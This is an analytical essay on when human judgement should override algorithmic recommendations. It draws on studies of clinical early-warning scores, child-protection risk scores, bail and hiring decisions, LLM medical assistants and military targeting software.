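Many hospitals use an early-warning score based on vital signs, oxygen and mental state. The score can miss a patient who looks wrong to a nurse or a parent. Britain introduced Martha's Rule after staff did not act on a family's concerns about their 13-year-old daughter, who died of sepsis. The rule allows anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, to ask for an urgent review. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* concludes that other bedside observations may be a better guide than changes in vital signs to which patients need more care. It also cites research on a Dutch score that records indicators of nurses' worry and improves the identification of patients at risk.

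A nurse who cannot explain her worry can still report it, and a model can learn how often such worries prove correct.

Software may be able to detect a nurse's worry even if nobody reports it. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes a model that uses patterns in how nurses work with the hospital's computer system. For example, a worried nurse might record a patient's pulse more often than the schedule requires. The model can draw on the nurse's judgement without being given the reason for it. However, it depends on a nurse having time to visit the patient.

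### From the ward to the headquarters

Commanders have fewer ways than doctors to find missing context and to learn from their mistakes. A radiologist's position is closer to a commander's than an emergency doctor's is:

| | Emergency doctor | Radiologist | Commander approving air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing context | Can question and examine the patient | Can read the notes or ring the ward | Depends on sensors, files and people elsewhere |
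| Learning the outcome | Often, within days | Sometimes, through later tests | Often incompletely, and sometimes never |
| Correcting a mistake | Can often change the treatment | Can often ask for another scan | Cannot undo a strike |
| Deception | Rare | Rare | A normal part of war |

A commander has never met the people in the building, so the emergency doctors' results are poor evidence that he has equally useful private information. He may know other things that matter, such as the purpose of the operation, but the hospital studies didn't test that kind of knowledge.

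The mistake of counting evidence twice probably carries over, because it isn't specific to medicine. If an analyst and a vision model both examine the same drone video and see a launcher, their agreement is weaker evidence than two sightings from different sources. Deception makes this worse, because a good decoy may fool both of them, and the model's agreement will make the analyst more confident. Diseases can be hard to recognise, but they don't change their appearance in response to new diagnostic software, as an adversary might.

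Commanders can only partly copy the way clinicians adjusted the sepsis tool's recommendations. A doctor can give half the recommended fluid and look at the patient again in an hour. A commander can't carry out half a strike, but he can keep a drone overhead, choose a smaller weapon, or approve one target on a list and hold back the rest. He has to do this before the attack, so he needs time during the stage that the system shortens.

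Armies could run the same kind of audit on their officers by pairing proposed targets that have identical records. Hospitals could do it because they learned what happened to many of the patients whom doctors sent home, at least those who came back. An army would also have to find out what was at the sites its officers refused to attack. Later satellite pictures might show whether a site was a school or a barracks, but they would seldom show whether a man whom an officer removed from a list of suspected fighters was in fact a fighter.

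## Evidence from child protection, courts and hiring

The emergency doctors knew something about their bleeding patients that a points score left out, but following a simple rule based on the score would still have led to fewer mistakes. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl explained that people can have real private information and still lose more than they gain by acting on it, because they also act on information that only seems important.

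### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. It gives one man a high chance of going tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because the leg is clearly broken and people with broken legs nearly always stay at home.

Most private information is weaker than this. According to the encyclopaedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl argued that mental-health professionals rarely have such clear evidence against a formula, and so can rarely justify ignoring it. A parole officer may notice that a prisoner seems sorry, for example, but she could be wrong, and a prisoner who is sorry may still reoffend. But almost every case has some unusual feature, so someone looking for a reason to override the formula will usually find something that seems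 like a good one.

Meehl had about 20 studies that compared people's predictions with a formula's. By 2000 William Grove and colleagues had reviewed 136, on subjects from medical diagnosis to success at college. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of counting, formulas clearly beat people in a third to nearly half of the studies, and people clearly beat formulas in 6 to 16 per cent. Meehl put the share of studies that favoured people at no more than 5 per cent, in a preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. People did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, although one would expect an interview to tell them what the records omit.

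These reviews mostly compare a person alone with a formula alone, so they do not test someone who sees the formula's answer and departs from it only occasionally. They also do not show that people's observations are worthless. In one early study, a formula was much better than staff at predicting which psychiatric patients would improve after shock therapy, even though its inputs were rather vague impressions of the kind that staff formed every day. The staff apparently noticed useful things but combined them badly.

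### When an override helps

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A person overrides 100 of its answers. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one:

change in correct decisions = wrong answers overridden − right answers overridden

The overrides therefore help only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases she picked. If it was wrong in 30 of them, she corrects 30 mistakes and makes 70 new ones, and the number of correct decisions falls to 860.

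| System's mistakes among the 100 overridden cases | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 860 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 940 |

Someone who finds 30 mistakes in the 100 cases she picks has some skill. The system is wrong in 10 per cent of all cases, so she has found its mistakes at three times the rate that random selection would. An audit like the one of the emergency doctors might well conclude that she knew something extra, but that isn't enough to justify reversing the system's answer, which was right in the other 70 cases.

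Overrides are harder to justify when the system is more accurate. If it were right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer would have only ten mistakes to correct. If she overrode 20 or more cases, at least ten of those overrides would be wrong, so she could not improve on the system's accuracy even if she corrected all ten mistakes.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose an agency considers leaving a child in danger four times as bad as a needless investigation. Staff who investigate against the system's advice then do more good than harm if more than one in five of the children they investigate are in danger. But staff who cancel investigations that the system recommends do more good than harm only if more than four in five of the children involved are safe. It would make sense for such an agency to let staff add investigations freely but require a supervisor's approval to drop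 one.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. One model estimates the chance that a child will have to live outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the family again. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the report. If the score for living outside the home is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

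For a time the software miscalculated some scores, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff could tell when the system was wrong, since giving them false scores on purpose would have been unethical. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

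Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received agency services, compared with 15 per cent of other investigated families in that range. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory, not much less than the 66 per cent for all reports with that label.

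The study is good evidence that people can catch a system's errors when they can look at the data behind it. It is weaker evidence about private information, because the correct records were in a database that staff could open. Staff had also learned to read those records before the score existed, so people who join the hotline later may not read them as well.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the correct one, since nobody knows what happened in the homes that staff did not visit. Some inputs had also changed as the case developed, for instance when the agency came to suspect a different adult. If an investigation revealed this, the higher recalculated score is partly a result of the staff's decision to investigate, so it isn't independent evidence that they were right. The researchers think such changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

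Even a correct score would not have settled whether to investigate, because staff also had to consider the allegation and any recent visits. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed hotline workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers relied on the score less when they knew things about a family that the model did not capture, and they knew that the score predicted something different from what they had to decide. Their organisation's expectations about using the tool also influenced them. The interviews explain why staff override the score but cannot show whether children were better off as a result.

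### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did measure what happened to the children. They ran a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, randomising whether staff could see a family's scores. The trial covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and all had to agree on whether to investigate each one. The score reflected the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. The model calculated it mainly from the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Staff therefore always had important information that the model lacked, and they had learned this in training.

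Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which avoid the problem of selective labels because they exist whether or not the agency investigated a family. Their index combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure. When staff could see the scores, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 per cent, though that result is less certain. Hotline reports about the same children did not clearly fall.

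The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the scores, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent. The teams also wrote about siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

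This trial is the strongest evidence in child protection that people can combine a system's output with context of their own. But it compared teams with and without the algorithm's scores, and had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. State law requires staff to investigate some allegations whatever the score.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how the algorithm would have done. They assumed that it would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They also assumed that the visit made no difference to children whom staff had investigated but the algorithm would have skipped. They tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps a child. At realistic values, the teams with scores did slightly better than the algorithm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The teams probably were better, since the assumption about visits favours the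 algorithm, but the trial does not establish this.

The algorithm also did not account for some of the staff's aims. It predicted foster care, whereas staff had to decide whether another visit would help. In the year before the report, the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score. Some staff also cared about treating groups of families equally, and relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

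Showing staff the scores also seems to have corrected a bias. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they couldn't see the scores, but at about the same rate when they could. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

### Bail judges without an algorithm

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant can go home until trial. In New York, they are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on the city's cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges also had. In a simulation, using the model's predictions to decide whom to jail could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent without changing the number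 of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to about 42 per cent without increasing missed dates.

The researchers could not check whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, but cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. Because a judge had actually released everyone the model left free, the researchers knew whether those defendants had returned to court.

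Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' own decisions, and found that it made better decisions than the judges. The model applies a judge's usual policy but leaves out anything specific to that day, such as how the defendant behaved in court or what mood the judge was in. If these details had mostly been useful private information, the judge should have done better than the model. The researchers concluded that judges were treating noise as signal.

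In the simulation, the model could also reduce violent crime and jail fewer people from minorities. Its gains therefore did not depend on allowing more violence or larger racial disparities, which a judge might have accepted more missed court dates to avoid.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in another large city who, unlike the New York judges, could override an algorithm's recommendations. It analysed 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants, those with the highest risk of a new arrest. The judges released 54 per cent of these defendants and jailed 12 per cent of those whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

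A judge who overrides the algorithm may simply want to release more people, which doesn't mean she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. With the share fixed, each disagreement amounts to a swap, where the judge releases one person the algorithm would jail and jails another it would release. The swap helps if the person she releases is less likely than the one she jails to miss court or be arrested again, which the study calls misconduct.

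Here too, cases reached judges more or less at random. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share of defendants she released. They then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at different release rates.

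They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error.

The study also estimates that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent among the defendants the judges actually released. That would mean the jailed defendants were on average less risky than the released ones, but the estimate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so they may not have been. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of defendants who committed misconduct, from about 132 to about 147 in every 1,000, because the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants.

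The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded information, so they probably made better use of information the algorithm left out. The judges read a report on each defendant that included details such as homelessness, the exact charge and signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial.

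These differences seem to reflect skill more than luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half quite well. But an organisation would struggle to pick the better judges from their CVs, because years of experience made no clear difference and police work was the only background that did. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

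In this city the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the study counts overrides for any other reason against them. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crimes, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The better judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the others were probably not giving up accuracy for fairness.

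Judges may also consider how a decision will look. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge who followed the algorithm has an excuse if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges may therefore follow or override some recommendations for reasons that have little to do with what they know about the defendant.

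A more cautious method gives a lower estimate of judges' mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His test counts a judge as mistaken only if neither her preferences nor any private information could explain her decisions, so the true share may be much higher. The two estimates concern different cities and questions, but the gap between 20 and 90 per cent partly reflects how far researchers allow for reasons they cannot see.

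### Managers who override a hiring test

Hiring managers usually meet the applicants, unlike these bail judges, who generally decided before the hearing. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that graded applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do, and workers hired afterwards stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one.

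When choosing from similar groups of applicants, managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner. If interviews had given these managers good private information, their exceptions should have improved their results. Angelova and colleagues note that the finding suggests discretion made hiring decisions less accurate.

Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Comparing managers' average results avoids some of this problem, because it doesn't require knowing each rejected applicant's outcome. Hoffman and colleagues also found that green applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired later stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

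A manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who will leave in a year to a mediocre one who will stay for three. The researchers had output data for some of the jobs and found little sign that managers were trading length of stay for output. The data did not cover everything a manager might value, such as whether someone helps colleagues. The jobs also had high turnover, so the result may not apply to choosing a surgeon, where the interviewers may know far more about what the work requires than any test can measure.

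### People and AI together

The findings of the Colorado trial and the bail study can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared people who had a score with people who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone. A system can improve people's decisions even if those people would do better still by following it every time.

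*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found this pattern on average. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23 standard deviations.

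Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. They also tended to outperform both when the person alone was better than the AI alone, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

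Expecting a person working with an AI to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. An organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software is more accurate. Comparing against the higher of two measured scores also raises the bar slightly, since part of the lead may be luck. An experiment in which the person and the AI see the same information can measure only how well people combine their reading of the evidence with the AI's, not the value of context that only the person has.

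The experiments also tested systems from before mid-2023. AI has since become more accurate at many tasks, so if the pattern holds, people's changes to the AI's answers should now make more decisions worse. That would not apply where the AI still lacks a decisive fact.

### Where people's context helped

People's contextual information helped most when it was important and they knew the system lacked it. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the county had deliberately left out of the model so that staff would have to use their own judgement. In Allegheny County, staff had the correct records. The bail judges had some extra details in a written report, but few were very informative, and most judges gave weight to the wrong ones. The radiologists who counted the same shadow twice had a similar problem, because most of what they knew came from the image the AI had already analysed.

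The Colorado teams also had to explain their reasons to one another before they could agree, whereas each bail judge decided alone. Discussion may have led the teams to discard weak hunches. However, Grimon and Mills could not show that larger teams prevented more harm, and discussion can also lead a group to a wrong decision.

Private information can help more when the system predicts something other than what people have to decide. The bail algorithm predicted almost exactly what judges had to consider by law. The child-protection scores predicted foster care, but staff could fully accept a prediction and still have a good reason not to visit the family. This mismatch also makes it harder to prove that an override was wrong.

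If a liaison officer has just visited a building and found a clinic inside, the commander has decisive information that the model lacks, much as in the broken-leg example. If he only thinks that the building looks wrong on the same video the model has analysed, he is closer to the bail judge. But wrongly attacking a civilian site is worse than wrongly sparing a military one. If he attacks only sites that are at least 90 per cent likely to be military, as in the example of the thousand sites, a hunch may be enough to cancel a strike even though it would be far too weak to justify ordering one.

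## Ways to supply the missing context

An organisation can give the system more context or help users add it themselves. Giving the system more data helps when the context exists in a form software can process. Helping users matters more when they know, or could find out, something the system lacks but don't think of using it.

### Notes, pictures and conversations

Older risk models have a fixed set of inputs. A child-protection model might use a child's age and the number of earlier reports about the family, but it can't use a caseworker's notes until somebody turns them into numbers or categories. A large language model can take the notes directly. It splits the text into short pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, and calculates how the pieces relate to one another. A sentence saying the father has moved out can therefore change how the model interprets an earlier sentence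 about his temper. Models that also handle images process small patches of a picture in much the same way, so they can take a written report together with a satellite photograph. Speech-recognition software can turn a phone call into text for the same model.

Such a model could compare a database entry that calls a building a barracks with a picture of a hopscotch grid outside it. This could repair several of the ways in which context gets lost, but each repair depends on something the model can't provide:

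| Why the context is missing | What a newer model could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | Work from a transcript of the hotline call | Somebody to record the call |
| It is in a separate database | Search there for notes on the same building | Access to that database |
| It is out of date | Notice that a picture contradicts an old label | A recent picture |
| A category removed the detail | Use the caller's own words | Somebody to have kept them |
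| The screen doesn't show it | Answer questions in plain English | A user who knows what to ask |
| The commander hasn't decided what he wants | Set out what each option assumes | His decision |

The hard part is often giving the system access to the missing context. For example, a language model connected only to the official target database would have missed the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

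A language model can't process all of an army's files at once, even if it has access to them. Other software usually searches for passages that seem relevant and gives the model only those, so the model may never receive a note that calls the building by another name. The problem is then to search well rather than to decide in advance what is relevant. Summaries written by language models also sometimes include claims that aren't in the sources, so a careful user has to check the sources, which uses some of the time the summary saved.

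### Maven's new checks

The most direct attempt to address missing context in targeting with software came after the Minab strike. Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence", a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in a report published by the Los Angeles Times. The functions check for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

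That comes from one unnamed source, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published error rates. The rates that matter are the share of bad targets the functions miss and the share of sound ones they flag. Take the 13,000 targets of the war with Iran, and suppose again that one record in a thousand contains a serious error. If the software catches 80 per cent of those 13 errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound targets, it will miss three bad targets and produce about 660 flags, of which about ten are real. At 20 minutes each, staff would need 220 hours to check the flags, or about six hours a day over the 38 days. That seems a modest amount of work for finding ten mistakes, but an analyst who has just dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag even if it is real.

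The benefit also depends on what people do once they know about the software. Even before Maven had these functions, some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale intelligence, and now they have better grounds to expect it. If reviewers used to catch half of the errors but stop looking because the software also catches half, the army gains only speed.

### When users leave facts out

A chatbot can take in any fact that its user types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this lets people supply the missing context themselves. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all adults in Britain, imagined themselves in a scenario, named the conditions they might have, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from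 staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was an internet search.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when they were given the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. They did worse on this than people without a model, and chose the right course of action no more often.

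The context disappeared in two places. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, which suggests that people hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many users then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. This is understandable, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users with no medical training had to pick the right one from a mostly wrong list.

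The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

These participants were acting out a script, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information. But the study identifies a problem that a more knowledgeable model won't solve by itself. Users have to decide which facts to pass on, and they turned to the model because they didn't know which facts mattered. An intelligence officer would choose better than a layman, but could still fail to mention that an informant has a land dispute with the man he named.

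Developers can't easily find such failures without real users. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, scores rose and were only weakly related to the results with real people.

### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested software that proposes plans from the data it already has. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software teams build planning tools and battle managers try them in simulated combat in Las Vegas. In DASH-2, held in 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build tools for matching weapons to targets.

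In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that human staff came up with three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the ten would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, and catching them takes more expertise than rejecting an absurd plan.

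The Air Force's own account is more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true, because the human plans may have had faults too. Henley adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Some missing context is evidently just a factor that developers left out in a hurry and can add once somebody notices.

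Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the next experiment, DASH-3, people typically took around 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were valid. The organisers saw no invented facts in the outputs.

This counts against the assumption that trained staff reliably bring the right context to a plan. It is weaker evidence about the software, partly because it compares the best machine result with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, which some DASH-2 tools had handled badly, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Any simulation can score a plan only against facts its designers put in. If none of them thought of a Thursday market beside the bridge, a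 plan to bomb the bridge on a Thursday would count as valid. Neither of Henley's articles names the models behind the tools, so it is hard to tell what the result implies for other systems.

The number of plans is another difficulty. In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each one would need 50 minutes for a single problem. In practice, software would have to rank them using the same data it used to generate them.

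The Air Force has continued the experiments this year. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports on a larger event in May, after which the colonel in charge said that decisions had again become faster and that data analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later experiment, in which a Space Force officer led a crew working alongside Air Force battle managers, and researchers collected data on the operators' workload. A test of missing context would need a different design, such as a scenario in which one operator knows a decisive fact that the software lacks.

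### Criticising a plan instead of proposing one

One lieutenant in DASH-3 said that the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from". A starting point can also discourage people from looking for their own options, as it seems to have done with some of the pilots in the flight-planning experiment. A system can avoid this by waiting until the person has a plan and then checking it for faults and omissions. That way, the person makes the plan using everything they know, including things they couldn't easily type into a chatbot.

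Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model in this way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinical officer fills in the patient's record. Whenever she finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the model. She sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a less serious problem, or a red pop-up for a serious one. She can ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up, though she can still keep her decision. She doesn't have to know what to ask, which removes one of the obstacles that Bean and colleagues found.

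Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. At each clinic, a random half of the clinical officers got the tool, which used GPT-4o. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. By their ratings, officers with the tool made 13 per cent fewer treatment errors and 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, which is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

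The raters saw only the notes. A clinical officer whose software flags gaps will write more down, which may make her care look better than it was. Patients' reports don't settle whether care improved. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A newer trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which still ran on GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients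 in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimate favoured the AI group, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Diagnoses and treatment plans, as written, again looked better with the tool. Because so few treatments failed in either group, the trial could have detected only a large benefit.

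The trial also shows how people respond to criticism from a machine. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice completely in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent, and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28 per cent. Some officers may have known something about the patient that the panel could not find in the record, but this is unlikely to explain most of the other 72 per cent.

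Getting the criticism right took Penda a lot of work, and most of the work concerned context:

- *Local conditions.* Early versions asked for tests that the clinics couldn't do and for details of patients' histories that staff didn't normally collect. Penda had to describe its clinics, along with Kenyan treatment guidelines, in the instructions to the model.
- *Thresholds.* When the tool raised too many alerts, staff began to ignore them. Penda made it more lenient about gaps in a patient's history, even though the complaints were often reasonable.
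- *Timing.* Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinical officer had usually explained the next steps to the patient, and didn't like to take them back.

A commander who has already briefed his superiors on a target may feel much the same, so a military version of the tool would have to flag reasons for doubt early.

Even with these changes, in the first month staff who saw the alerts resolved only slightly more of the serious problems than colleagues who never saw them. Penda then coached the staff and showed each of them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell, but this measure also counts against someone who ignores an alert for a good reason. An army that ranked its officers this way could discourage the overrides it most needs.

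### Telling people what the system lacks

A simpler remedy is to list on the screen the facts the system did not consider. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 664 people, who estimated house prices with a model's help. Everyone saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. One group received no warning. Another received a single message at the start naming the three missing facts, and a third received the message and also saw those facts highlighted next to every house. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

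The constant reminders changed how people worked, especially those who had spent a lot of time browsing for homes. Without reminders, these participants tended to ignore the model and rely on their own reading of the facts, but many who saw the reminders started from the model's price and adjusted it for the bathrooms and materials, which is roughly what they should have done.

Constant reminders did not reliably make people's estimates more accurate. People beat the model by an average of about $17,500 per house with no message and about $20,200 with constant reminders, a difference that could be due to chance. The single message at the start made inexperienced people less accurate than they would have been with no message.

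One reason may be that people in every group discovered the useful facts for themselves. They had only eight facts to look at, and they saw the right answer after each practice house. An officer with 179 data sources and little feedback might gain more from a reminder. But a bare list of missing facts can also mislead people. The list in the experiment included both the bathrooms, which mattered a good deal, and the type of heating, which added almost nothing to what the model could infer from the other facts. During practice, the messages led inexperienced people to give the heating more weight. Some people also take a list of omissions as a reason to ignore the system altogether. One participant wrote that the predictions were no help, "especially since they were missing information".

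A better notice would show how much each missing fact is likely to matter, for example how much two extra bathrooms usually add to the price. Developers can estimate this only for facts that they have measured somewhere. For other facts, the notice can do little more than remind users to consider what they know, and users soon stop noticing a reminder that appears on every case.

### Showing the situation or explaining the advice

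Much research on decision support tries to make systems explain their recommendations. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared this with showing people more information about the situation. Their 180 participants commanded an imaginary spacecraft and decided whether a probe should land on Mars or abort. They looked at six charts of the planned descent, made a provisional decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under particular weather conditions.

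Some participants first saw context screens on the probe's position, the weather and the angle of entry. Others got a one-sentence explanation with the recommendation, for example that the heating looked risky. A third group got both and a fourth got neither. People with neither made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for those given context, an explanation or both.

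Explanations and context affected people's reliance on the AI differently. Participants who had only an explanation changed their answer to match the AI's slightly more often, while those who saw the context were better at recognizing when the AI was wrong. This makes sense, since the AI failed in certain weather and only the context screens showed the weather. The explanations also accompanied both good and bad advice, and a sentence of reasons can make bad advice more persuasive.

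The researchers took the results for two of the four groups, those with neither aid and those with context alone, from their earlier experiments, so the comparison is weaker than if they had randomly assigned everyone at the same time. The context was also information that the AI had already used, so the study supports showing people information the system already has, but it doesn't show whether they would add information the system has never had. Participants also took longer when they had more information to look at, which wasn't a disadvantage in an experiment without a time limit.

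### Dates, sources and first judgements

If a screen shows the age and source of each fact, the user can discount the old ones. The date must be when somebody last confirmed the fact. Otherwise, if an analyst copies a ten-year-old entry into a new target file, the entry will look fresh even though nobody has rechecked it. Showing the source also helps prevent double counting, because the user can see when two databases rely on the same old report.

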